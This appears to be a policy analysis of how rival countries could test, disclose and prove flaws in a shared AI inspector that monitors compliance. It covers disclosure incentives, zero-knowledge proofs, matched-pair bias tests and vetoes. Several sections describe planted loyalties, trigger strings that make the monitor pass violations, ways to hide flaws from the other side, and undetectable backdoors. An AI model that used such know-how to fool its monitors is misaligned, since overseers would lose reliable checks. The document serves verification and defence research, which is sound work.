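| Simecek and colleagues, average small model told where to look | 54% | 0.8 |

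AI has probably pushed q above 25% for flaws that common tools find easily, so B would do best to report those. For obscure flaws, q may still be very low. B can estimate q by running the AI testers that A is likely to use and counting how often they find the flaw. B would then hide the flaws that A is least likely to discover, which are also the most dangerous to A.

The side with better testers has more findings it could withhold. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the strongest model found 116 flaws and the weakest found 13. If A had the stronger model, it would probably know most of what B found, so B would have good reason to report. But A could withhold most of its own findings at little risk.

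### The American government's version of the choice

The United States faces a similar decision when one of its agencies discovers a vulnerability in widely used software. In the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), several agencies decide whether to tell the developer, who can repair the flaw, or keep it secret so the government can go on using it. Ablon's slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* list the interests a government has to weigh: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and partnerships with other countries.

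Rediscovery matters here for the same reason as in the model. If an enemy is unlikely to find the flaw, keeping it secret puts fewer Americans at risk. Clary concludes from the RAND figures that the VEP could be working properly even if it disclosed very little. If a government with a duty to protect its own citizens can reasonably keep most of its discoveries secret, A and B will be even less willing to share theirs, since their disclosures would go straight to a rival.

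The VEP also shows the risk of leaks, which rediscovery rates leave out. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools belonging to the US National Security Agency, so other people learned about the flaws without having to find them. B should therefore include in q the chance that A's spies will steal B's list of flaws. Herr and colleagues note that somebody else had already discovered one of the five serious vulnerabilities in that leak, though they warn against drawing a general rate from such a small and possibly unusual sample.

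A and B could each set up an internal review like the VEP, which might strengthen the officials in each country who want flaws repaired. But neither country could check the other's review.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Honest sharing allows the countries to estimate how many flaws neither has found. If A reports a flaws, B reports b, and m of them match, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

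Suppose A reports 12 flaws and B reports 10, and six flaws appear on both lists. B found half of the flaws that A found. If B also found half of those that A missed, then B's 10 are half of all the flaws, so there are about 20 in total. The two countries found 16 different flaws between them, which leaves about four that neither found.

Now suppose B withholds the four flaws that only it found. It reports six, all of which A has also reported. The estimated total is 12 × 6 / 6 = 12, so no flaws seem to remain unreported. In fact, about eight flaws would still be in the inspector after the repairs, and B would know how to use four of them.

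A might notice that the reports match too well. If A knows from practice models that it usually finds about 60% of flaws, the chance that it found all six of the flaws B reported is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. B can avoid suspicion by also reporting one of the four flaws it is hiding. Even without any hiding, A would have found at least six of B's seven flaws about 16% of the time. With the seventh flaw reported, the estimate would be 14 flaws in total, one of them unseen.

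The estimate is rough even when both sides are honest. With five matches instead of six, about seven flaws would seem to remain, and with seven matches, about two.

The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, so a flaw A has found is no more likely than any other to turn up in B's search. This is rarely true, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find. In Simecek and colleagues' main test, all ten models found 21 of the 95 flaws, and none found 11. Two hypothetical searchers might always find those 21, never find those 11, and have an equal, independent chance of finding each of the other 63. If that chance matched the models' average, they would together find about 67 flaws. The formula would estimate a total of 74, leaving seven, when 28 actually remained. If A and B both rely on similar AI testers, they should expect the estimate to be too low. If they use very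 different methods, it could be too high, because the countries would rarely find the same flaw.

The countries also have to agree on what counts as a match. Kim and colleagues treat two reports as duplicates if one minimal repair would block both attacks. An inspector's weights have no single line to repair, but A and B could retrain a copy on the examples in A's report and see whether B's attack still works. This test would be imperfect because retraining may fix several unrelated faults at once.

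A country that wants to delay the agreement can inflate the estimate by reporting trivial flaws, so only flaws above an agreed severity should count. If B adds ten trivial flaws to its original ten, and A reported none of them, the estimated total doubles to 40 and the number unseen rises from four to 14. A country will also never report a loyalty it planted itself, so the overlap between the reports can't show how many planted loyalties remain.

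### What outside evaluators have agreed with AI companies

AI companies and outside evaluators have recently had to negotiate who may publish what. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

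OpenAI announced pilots with four evaluators in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one evaluator's terms:

- Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
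- It can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. Transluce likewise says its access falls short of that level.

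These terms mainly limit what an evaluator can reveal about a company. They need to do little about an evaluator that keeps quiet about a flaw it finds, because V is close to zero for an evaluator, which has no secret training run and whose reputation depends on finding flaws. Between rivals, V can be very large. Each country is also both the evaluator and the evaluated, so its reports could expose its own methods as well as the other side's secrets. A and B also have no equivalent of a board committee above them both.

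Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe other risks that an ordinary evaluation contract does not have to deal with. Cooperation could reveal sensitive national-security information, improve a rival's AI relative to one's own, or let the rival plant a backdoor in something the two sides build together. They still consider verification one of the more suitable areas for cooperation. As an example of a country helping a rival with safety because both would benefit, they describe how the United States shared basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. B may be willing to report a flaw on the same basis, if the explanation does not reveal how B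 found it.

### Five rules for sharing

| Rule | What the countries exchange | Best suited to | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private veto | Only "accept" or "reject" | Planted loyalties found by secret methods | Accept and keep a trick, or reject to cause delay |
| Full disclosure | Every finding as it arises, with the inputs that trigger it | False alarms | Wait for the other side's findings before deciding what to report |
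| Simultaneous opening | Complete reports that both sides have fixed in advance | Missed violations | Leave a flaw out of the report |
| Disclosure to a referee | Full reports to a neutral body, which arranges repairs | Leaks | Infiltrate the referee, or work out the flaw from the repair |
| Severity-only summaries | The number and seriousness of the flaws | An early warning of leaks or planted loyalties | Exaggerate or invent flaws |

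Full disclosure gives engineers the most information, but it rewards whoever reports last. If B reads A's findings before reporting its own, it no longer has to guess q. It can report only what A has already found and keep its other findings secret.

Simultaneous opening removes this advantage. Each country writes its report, hands over a commitment to it by a fixed date, and opens that commitment only after receiving the other's. B therefore has to decide what to leave out while it is unsure what A knows. The agreement should allow only one commitment per country, since B could otherwise prepare several reports and open whichever suited it best. It should also treat a refusal to open as a rejection of the inspector.

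The weakness is that B can explain any omission by saying it missed the flaw. To deter B from hiding flaws, both countries need evidence of what B knew. The sealed testing room could keep an encrypted log of every test, and both sides could commit to its contents. If A reported a flaw that B had left out, a referee could search B's log to see whether B had triggered it. B could still avoid detection by finding the flaw at home on a similar model and never triggering it in the room.

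A referee is most useful for leaks, because describing a leak can reveal the secret. If the inspector's answers give away A's training method, A wants the flaw repaired without having to tell B the method. There is a precedent for letting an outsider see both versions of a document. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from its model Opus 4.6, then published its opinion of the redactions. But METR did not have to worry that Anthropic was hiding an attack on it, while A and B would each fear that the other had a spy on the referee's staff.

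Repairing a flaw can also reveal it. Bagnall points out that language models make it easier to work out an attack from a software patch. A could similarly compare the inspector before and after a repair to learn what B had found, and perhaps how B found it. The referee should combine several repairs into one update to make each one harder to pick out.

A summary that lists only a flaw's severity reveals nothing about B's methods, but engineers can't use it to repair the flaw and A has no reason to believe it. The summary becomes much more useful if B can prove that the flaw is real without revealing how B found it. B can use the private veto without proving anything, which is an advantage for B but will also make A suspect B of stalling.

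A and B could use different rules for different findings. They could open committed reports on false alarms and missed violations, send those on leaks to a referee, and each keep a veto for anything they will not explain. They could also borrow a term from Transluce and Apollo Research by requiring each country to disclose whether its report omits anything and how that affects the report's conclusions. This would let a country that is only protecting its methods say so honestly, although one that is hiding a trick would lie.

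### Making it riskier to hide a flaw

The countries can also change V and L. Replacing the inspector regularly would reduce V, because a hidden trick might not work on the next one. Agreeing on a heavy penalty for using an unreported flaw would increase L. Only the ratio of V to L matters, so either halving V or doubling L lowers the threshold from 25% to about 14%. Doing both lowers it to about 8%, which is still above the 5.7% that Ablon and Bogart found for the first year.

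A more direct approach is to raise q. A neutral team could secretly plant known flaws in the models that A and B test. The team catches B if B hides one of these flaws and the log shows that B triggered it. Since B can't tell which flaws the team planted, it has to treat every flaw it finds as possibly planted. With a 5.7% chance that A will find any genuine flaw, q reaches 25% if a little over a fifth of the flaws B finds are planted.

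The traps would have to go into the sibling models that the countries test and never install, since nobody wants deliberate flaws in a working inspector. B could then look for traps by trying each trick on several siblings, because a genuine flaw often carries over from one sibling to another and a flaw planted in only one would not. To prevent this, the neutral team would have to plant the same flaw in many siblings and keep B from attacking an unaltered one for comparison.

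## Proving a flaw without revealing how it was found

A country may want the inspector repaired but be unwilling to show its evidence of a flaw. Suppose B discovers that the inspector passes any training run, however large, if the log contains a certain string of 30 random-looking characters. B found the string with a search program that its intelligence service wrote, and A's engineers could learn a lot about that program by studying the string.

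B might also need to protect a spy in A's company who told it where to look. If B found the flaw by running the inspector on B's own records, the evidence may contain the secrets the inspector is supposed to keep.

A knows only that its rival claims to have found a serious flaw, refuses to show it and wants a delay. To be sure the claim isn't just an excuse for the delay, A needs to know that the flaw is in the agreed inspector, that the input that triggers it could occur in actual use, that the inspector's verdict on that input is wrong, and that the mistake matters.

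Software companies and the outsiders who find faults in their products have a similar problem. According to *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, by Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, the company worries that the finder is exaggerating, and the finder worries that the company will cut the reward once it has seen the fault. The finder often sends a video of the attack as proof, but such videos are easy to fake.

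### Five ways to convince the other side

| Method | What A learns | Whom the countries must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the failing input | The input, and clues to B's methods | Nobody, since A can rerun it | Minutes |
| Hand over a different input with the same fault | Only the substitute | Nobody, since A can rerun it | B's search for a substitute |
| Rerun the input in the sealed testing room, with a yes-or-no result | One bit | The room's machines, and a program that decides the correct verdict | Minutes, plus wiping the machines |
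| Show the input to a referee | The referee's conclusion | The referee's judgement and secrecy | Days, and staff whom both countries accept |
| Give a zero-knowledge proof | That the flaw exists, plus anything the wording gives away | The proof software and the wording | Hours of computing, after long preparation |

B should hand over the failing input whenever it can accept the risk of doing so. A can then run it, see the wrong verdict and start on a repair the same day. A also gains an input that fools the inspector, so neither country should rely on the inspector until it is repaired.

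If the string is too revealing, B can look for a plainer input that fails in the same way. It might notice that the string resembles a garbled date, then find that ordinary logs with malformed dates also get through. A few hundred simple queries could have found that flaw, so showing it to A reveals almost nothing about B's search program. A might repair the handling of dates without stopping the original string, but B can check this by trying the string on the repaired inspector. Some flaws have no plainer input that triggers them. A planted loyalty, for example, may respond to only one phrase.

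In the sealed room, B enters the string and the machines release only "yes, the verdict was wrong" or "no". A's own machines must give the same answer as the others, so B can't fake a yes. But A's machines also read the input, so the countries have to wipe or destroy them afterwards. The room needs a way to decide whether the verdict was wrong. If a short program can decide this, A can read the program in advance. If it takes human judgement, A must either see the input or trust somebody who has.

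A referee can supply that judgement, and B can limit what the referee learns by submitting, say, 50 records, 49 of them decoys, and asking for the correct verdict on each. The referee never sees the inspector's verdicts, so doesn't know which record fools the inspector. The sealed room then compares the referee's verdict with the inspector's on the one record that isn't a decoy.

With a zero-knowledge proof, B's machine runs the inspector on the string and produces a proof that A's computer can check without ever receiving the string. If B isn't allowed to take the weights home, its machine still has to do this inside the sealed room. The proof should go only to A, because A would not want B to carry such a large file out of a building that contains the weights.

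### What B would have to prove

Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant can prove that their income is below the limit without revealing the income. The limit is public, the income is the secret, and the result is a public yes or no. B's statement has the same structure but is more complicated:

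"I know an input x, valid under the agreed rules, for which the model with this commitment gives the wrong verdict."

Let C be the commitment that both countries signed before testing, and let W be the inspector's whole package of weights, instructions and settings. B proves that it knows an x and a W for which

Commit(W) = C, V(x) = 1 and M(W, x) ≠ R(x)

Here V is a program that checks whether an input is valid, M(W, x) is the inspector's verdict on x, and R(x) is the correct verdict. A and B agree on V and R in advance.

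The words "I know" matter because a failing input almost certainly exists for any large model, so A would learn nothing new from a proof of existence alone. Proof systems of this kind guarantee that whoever passes the check has such an input.

The validity check V keeps B from feeding the inspector random bytes and calling the result a flaw. V might check that the file has the agreed format, that its dates are in order and that the named chips could have done the work in the time. It has to be strict enough to stop B from proving trivial flaws, but if it is too strict, it may exclude the odd-looking records that a cheat would use.

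The commitment ties the proof to the agreed inspector. Without it, B could alter a few weights and prove a flaw in its own version. The package must also fix any randomness. If the inspector chooses words partly at random, B could run it on a harmless record thousands of times until one run goes wrong, then prove only that run. Green and colleagues describe the same loophole in software that uses random numbers for protection. Their remedy is to have the party checking the proof, called the verifier, choose the random numbers.

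The hardest part is establishing the correct verdict. For a ceiling on computation, R can be a short program that adds up the computation used by all the jobs that pass weights to each other and compares the total with the limit. But no such program exists for a ban on training with data about making pathogens more dangerous, because someone has to read the data and decide whether it counts. If A and B could write R for every rule, they would install R instead of an AI inspector.

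In some cases, B can avoid this by taking a lawful record and inserting a breach from a catalogue that both countries have approved. B then proves that it followed these steps, so the correct verdict must be "breach". This reveals which catalogue B used, but not which entry. For a breach outside any catalogue, a panel could read the record and sign its fingerprint together with the correct verdict. B would then prove that it has this signature, but it would again be trusting referees.

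### Proofs about ordinary software

Researchers have already produced such proofs for conventional programs. DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for two early demonstrations and announced them in *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021). In one, a team proved that it could open a smart lock without the key but did not reveal how. In the other, a researcher took about eight minutes to convince another party of a memory fault in GRIT, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance.

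Green and colleagues describe the work on the lock in detail. Their method has five steps:

1. The prover runs the program on the secret input and records every step.
2. A set of equations checks that each step follows from the previous one under the processor's rules.
3. The prover makes a second list of everything the program read from or wrote to memory, sorted by address. More equations check that each read returned the last value written there.
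4. The prover shows that the two records contain the same memory entries.
5. A last equation checks that something happened which should have been impossible, such as the lock opening.

The verifier learns that all the equations hold but never sees the values in them. The fourth step shows how this can work. The prover commits to two secret lists, a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …, and only then learns a random number r. The equations check that

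(a₁ − r)(a₂ − r)… = (b₁ − r)(b₂ − r)…

If the lists are 2, 5, 7 and 7, 2, 5, and r is 11, both products are −216. If the prover had changed the 5 to a 6 in the second list, that list's product would be −180. Two different lists can still have equal products for a few values of r, but r comes from such a large range that a cheating prover has almost no chance of getting one of those values.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) extended such proofs to larger programs, including OpenSSL, which protects a large share of internet traffic. The flaw it proved in OpenSSL was Heartbleed, which let an attacker read other people's passwords from a server's memory.

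| Proof | Steps of the program | Time to prove | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and colleagues, easiest lock exercise | 2,392 | 22 seconds | 295 MB |
| Green and colleagues, longest lock exercise | 50,823 | 7.6 minutes | 6 GB |
| Cuéllar and colleagues, GRIT | 5,000 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | 845 MB |
| Cuéllar and colleagues, FFmpeg video software | 79,000 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 19 GB |
| Cuéllar and colleagues, OpenSSL | 1,300,000 | 36 hours 45 minutes | 460 GB |

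All of these flaws were in practice exercises or were already public and fixed. The experiments therefore show that the proofs work, but not whether a suspicious company would accept one and act on it.

The statement being proved can itself reveal information. Both teams reveal roughly how many steps the program took. The OpenSSL proof also revealed what types of instruction carried the leaked data, but not that the fault involved "heartbeat" messages, which were the key to the attack. Green and colleagues note that a prover can hide the running time by adding useless steps. B would similarly pad its input to a standard length, because A could learn something from knowing that a flaw needs a record of exactly 6,213 words.

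Cuéllar and colleagues had to define a leak before they could prove one. They labelled each password with the connection it belonged to, and counted it as a leak if the server sent data with that label to a different connection. The labels had to be simple enough for a verifier to approve without knowing the attack, and they couldn't hint at where the fault was. The system reports a leak only when the leak is certain, so it can't prove every real one. A and B could accept the same limitation and allow proofs only for clear breaches.

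The paired records that testers use to look for leaks in an AI inspector could also be used to prove a flaw. B would show that it knows two lawful records that differ only in a protected detail but get different answers from the inspector. Neither country would have to say which answer is correct.

Green and colleagues warn that if the statement to be proved is badly chosen, a proof can pass every check and still mean nothing. Rivals would have even more trouble choosing a good statement than a company and a bug hunter would, since each rival would want wording that favours its own claims. They should settle the wording before testing, when neither knows which flaws it will have to prove.

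The rivals can also choose who can check the proof. Cuéllar and colleagues used an interactive method, in which only the verifier who takes part has reason to be convinced. Green and colleagues produced a file that anyone can check. B might want such a file to show its allies that it isn't stalling. But other countries would also learn from the file that the inspector has a flaw, so A would probably prefer the interactive method.

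### What a proof costs for a language model

The proof methods used for ordinary programs would be far too slow for a large language model. The OpenSSL proof covered about ten steps per second. A model with 32 billion weights does roughly 64 billion multiplications and additions for each token. If each took one step, the proof for a single token would take about 200 years at that rate.

Specialised systems avoid this because a language model mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and there are efficient proofs for such multiplications. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main technique, called sumcheck. The prover and verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the remaining problem halves. A sum of a billion terms therefore takes about 30 rounds.

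The prover still has to do much more than run the model. According to Xia and colleagues, AI chips are fast at low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for and commit to every intermediate value as well as the answer.

Even so, proving has become much faster since the 803-second result Cankaya cites for a model with 13 billion weights. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, handles a model that uses about 16 billion of its 401 billion weights for each token. Solberg reports that it proves about 111 tokens per second on one chip when it works on 24 stretches of text at once.

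Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a factor of 70 to 95 for Anthropic's system. If an inspector needs six minutes to judge a record, a proof would take between four and ten hours. That is too slow for every record, but easily fast enough to prove one serious flaw.

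The greater obstacle is that these systems were built for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) is about a user who wants to know which model produced an answer. The user wrote the prompt, so the proof has to hide only the weights. B needs to hide the prompt from A, whose company may have made the weights. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so they could reveal something about B's string.

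The reverse arrangement, with a hidden input and public weights, is possible in principle. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes proofs of this kind, in which the prover publishes a fingerprint of the input. After the repair, B could reveal the string and use the fingerprint to show that it is the one B had all along. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also offers an option to hide the input, but at a far smaller scale. Wang projects that a proof would take about 14 minutes for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and measured complete blocks only for smaller versions.

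Three further problems would need work before B could use a proof for a real inspector:

- **Length.** Solberg's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and Anthropic's system works on stretches of 1,024. An inspector that opens dozens of files reads far more. It also uses search tools and an output filter, and the proof would have to cover those programs as well.
- **Reasoning.** By default, Anthropic's proof checks only one token of the answer. If the inspector writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, B has to prove the whole text, as Solberg's system can.
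- **Exact arithmetic.** The systems prove statements about a version of the model that uses whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A could therefore object that B had found a flaw in the conversion and not in the inspector.

The countries can remove the last objection by installing the whole-number version as the inspector from the start. This would also make its answers exactly repeatable, which they want for other reasons. The conversion seems to reduce ability only slightly. On two newer models, Solberg found that it changed scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points.

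Proving only a random sample of the model's layers takes less computation than proving them all, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one such run on a model with 70 billion weights. Sampling is less suitable between rivals. Under Wang's formula, if A checks a quarter of the layers and B has falsified just one, A is guaranteed only a 25% chance of catching B. Eight independent checks would raise this to 90%, but they would use up most of the computation that sampling saves.

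### When a true proof misleads

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined schemes in which a company proves that its secret model is accurate or fair. They played a dishonest company that knew the test data in advance, and designed training data so that a model honestly trained on it would do well on the test and badly elsewhere. The attack worked without breaking the cryptography. One model scored over 99% on the test data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. They judged six of nine published schemes to be at least partly vulnerable.

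This undermines claims about how often the inspector is right, such as a proof that a repaired inspector handles 3,000 known records correctly, but not a proof that B knows one failing input, because B doesn't claim to have more than one. Luck and colleagues' remedy is test data that is independent of the model and its training data. The fresh records for testing a repair should therefore be chosen only after A has committed to the repaired model.

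### Proving bias with matched pairs

Some flaws appear only as a pattern across many verdicts. Suppose A suspects that B's engineers, who took part in the later training, taught the inspector to be harder on A. One wrong verdict against A would prove little, since the inspector makes mistakes about everyone's records. A has to show that the mistakes favour B, and would like to do so without giving B all of its test cases.

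A writes 400 matched pairs of records. Both records in a pair describe the same training run, with the same chips, dates and amount of computation. A makes one look like its own work and the other like B's, for example by changing the site names and the language of the comments. Whatever the correct verdict is, it should be the same for both records, so the countries don't need R.

1. A commits to each pair separately and gives B the 400 fingerprints.
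2. B picks 40 pairs at random. A opens them, and B's experts check that the two records in each pair really match.
3. The other 360 pairs run in the sealed room, where the machines check them against their fingerprints.
4. Only three counts leave the room: the pairs with equal verdicts, the pairs in which the inspector was harsher on A's version, and those in which it was harsher on B's.

The second step should stop A from slipping in pairs where its own version contains an extra breach. If a tenth of the pairs are invalid, the chance that all 40 of them escape B's sample is

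(360/400) × (359/399) × … × (321/361) ≈ 1.2%

The counts leak very little. Three numbers that add up to 360 have 65,341 possible combinations, so they carry at most 16 bits.

Suppose the verdicts are equal in 318 pairs, harsher on A in 33 and on B in nine. If the inspector treated both countries alike, each of the 42 unequal pairs would be equally likely to go against A or B. The chance of 33 or more going against A would then be about one in 7,400.

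B shouldn't accept this result yet, because A could have produced it with far fewer than 40 invalid pairs. If 16 of the 33 were invalid, the valid pairs would split 17 to nine, and a result at least that bad for A would occur by chance about one time in twelve. A sample of 40 pairs has an 18% chance of missing all 16 invalid ones. Opening 100 pairs would reduce that chance to 0.9%, but A would have to write more pairs to keep enough for the test. The number of pairs to open therefore depends on how large a bias A expects to show.

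A could also cheat with valid pairs. An unbiased inspector might be harsher on A's version in 1% of pairs and on B's in another 1%. If A tried 40,000 pairs in advance, it would find about 400 that went against it and could submit only those. Luck and colleagues' remedy applies here too, in the opposite direction. A should commit to its pairs before it has access to the finished inspector, and B's engineers should not see any of them until training ends.

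The method works best for a general bias, such as a harsher reading of comments in A's language. It can't hide a trigger phrase that appears in every pair, because the first pair B opened would reveal the phrase.

### A limited veto without reasons

Sometimes B may have nothing it can safely show. If only three people in A's company know about a weakness, A can infer from even a perfect zero-knowledge proof that one of them has probably talked. The agreement could therefore let each country reject a limited number of inspectors without giving reasons.

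States already have a similar right over human inspectors. The standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires the agency to get a state's consent before assigning an inspector to that state. The state may object at any time, and the agency then proposes someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the agency's board.

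Iran's use of this right has caused several disputes. It turned away 38 inspectors in January 2007, a month after the United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on it. In 2010, it barred two inspectors and accused them of false reporting, but the agency stood by their work. In September 2023, it withdrew its acceptance of several more. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said this removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to Iran. He acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted the decision but condemned it as seriously harmful to the agency's work. Iran blamed political pressure from the United States and European governments.

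The argument was about Iran's motives, since nobody disputed its right to object. Motives are hard to establish when a state doesn't have to explain itself. The 2023 case also shows that a veto can remove the inspectors who know a country best. B would have a similar reason to reject whichever AI inspector was best at catching its violations.

If a country refuses an IAEA inspector, the agency has others it can send. A and B might have only one AI inspector, so a veto could leave them with no inspection. They should agree on a temporary arrangement, such as visits by human inspectors, that applies until a replacement is ready. This arrangement should be at least as intrusive as the AI inspector, so that a country gains nothing by waiting.

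Two vetoes per country would be a reasonable limit. Under the sample schedule, each veto would waste at least 19 weeks of testing, so a country that used both could delay the process by about nine months, plus the time needed to build replacements. After that, it would have to support any rejection with one of the five kinds of evidence.

The replacement must also avoid the flaw B suspects. If B suspects a planted loyalty in the underlying model from A's company, another inspector trained from that model is no improvement. B would have to say whether it is vetoing one inspector or the underlying model, which gives A a hint about what B has found.

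### Repairing a flaw that B will not describe

A's engineers can learn from a proof that there is a flaw, but not what to change. B could therefore ask for a repair much broader than the flaw, such as having the software rewrite every record before the inspector reads it. The software could replace job names with numbers, put dates in one format and remove any text that isn't code or ordinary language. This would disable B's string along with many other possible triggers, and A couldn't tell which change mattered. But the rewriting might also remove evidence of real breaches, so both countries would have to repeat their sampling tests.

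B could instead supply secret training examples that teach the inspector to handle the flaw correctly. A would have good reason to refuse, because secret examples are also an ideal way to plant a loyalty to B. Opening a random sample doesn't solve the problem. Suppose B commits to 5,000 examples and A opens 500. If ten are malicious, A has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. But if B is honest and ten examples contain the string it wants to protect, A has the same chance of seeing the string. A neutral referee could check every example without showing A the string, provided both countries trust the referee.

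Checking the repair can also reveal the flaw. After each repair attempt, B tries its string and reports whether it still works. If A can think of 1,024 possible causes, it could fix half of them, use B's report to tell which half contains the cause, and then split that half again. Ten rounds would identify the cause, but the sample schedule allows only two repair rounds, which would narrow the list to 256.

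B needs to test more than the original string, because a repair may block that string but not similar ones. After A has committed to the repaired inspector, B should use its search program to generate new strings. If some of them still work, B can prove the flaw again without revealing any of them.

If the countries suspect a planted loyalty, they should replace the underlying model instead of repairing the inspector, because retraining may leave other trigger phrases working. Replacement also reveals the least about B's evidence, since A's engineers never have to know what was wrong.

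## What a passed test permits

If both countries accept the inspector after testing, the agreement should record each result narrowly. It should state who tested the package, the package's fingerprint, the dates of the test, the tester's access and budget, and that the tester reported no flaw above the agreed severity.

The word "reported" matters because a tester can find a flaw and keep quiet. Also, neither country can learn from a pass whether the other is obeying the rules, since the test covered only the inspector.

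### How far a clean test lowers the risk

Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that the inspector has a serious flaw, and that its own testers would find such a flaw 60% of the time. Out of 1,000 inspectors like this one, 100 would be flawed. A's testers would catch 60 of them and pass the other 40, along with the 900 sound ones. So 40 of the 940 that pass are flawed, and a passed test lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 4.3%.

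If p is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the chance that the tester finds and reports it, the chance after a clean test is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Chance of a flaw before the test | d = 5% | d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 23.1% | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 9.1% |

A can estimate d by running its testers on practice models with known flaws, but the estimate will be too high for flaws that a rival has hidden more carefully. A should also do the calculation separately for each kind of failure. If its testers find 90% of the faults that cause false alarms but only 5% of planted loyalties, a clean test is strong evidence that the inspector has no false-alarm faults but almost no evidence that it has no planted loyalty. A country that starts out thinking a flaw is 50% likely will still put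 the chance at 28.6% after the inspector passes a fairly good test, so testing alone won't settle deep distrust.

B's acceptance is much weaker evidence for A. Suppose B's testers also find 60% of serious flaws, but B reports only a tenth of what they find, keeping the rest for its own use. B would then report six of the 100 flawed inspectors and accept 94, so its acceptance lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 9.5%. If A's own test has already come back clean, B's acceptance lowers the chance from 4.3% to 4.0%. Each country should therefore rely mainly on its own test, because its own testers have little reason to hide the results from it.

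The other side's acceptance is stronger evidence that the inspector lacks a flaw when the flaw would hurt that side too. B does not want an inspector that leaks everybody's secrets or mistakes ordinary power cuts for breaches. If B would report nine-tenths of such flaws, its acceptance alone lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 4.9%, and both tests together lower it to 2.0%. Acceptance also helps politically, because B will find it harder to dismiss a later finding by saying it never trusted the inspector.

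Multiplying the two results assumes that the searches are independent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why even backup programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose half of all serious flaws are easy to find and half are hard, and each tester has a 95% chance of finding an easy one and a 25% chance of finding a hard one. Each tester still finds 60% on average. If two honest testers both found nothing, the chance that a serious flaw remained would be 3.0%, compared with 1.7% if all flaws were equally hard to find.

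### Catching or removing a flaw that the test missed

Some flaws may be impossible for any tester to detect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for some networks, nobody can reliably distinguish a model its trainer has tampered with from an untampered one, even with access to all the weights.

The countries can still defend themselves while the inspector is working. At that point they have something the testers lacked, which is the record containing the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this situation as a game:

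1. An attacker chooses an honest model and the kind of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker alters the model so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger and almost always agrees with the honest model elsewhere.
4. A defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

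The defender can predict the model's answer on a given input from its answers on other inputs. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the model's actual answer differs from the prediction. With unlimited computing power, this works if the attacker has changed few enough answers, though the method tolerates fewer changes as the type of model becomes more flexible. A trigger of 30 random characters would almost never turn up in ordinary records, so it changes very few answers.

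Computing power is the obstacle. Christiano and colleagues found a fast defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, when the inputs are uniformly random. But they also showed, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for general programs of reasonable size, and a language model is closer to a general program than to a decision tree.

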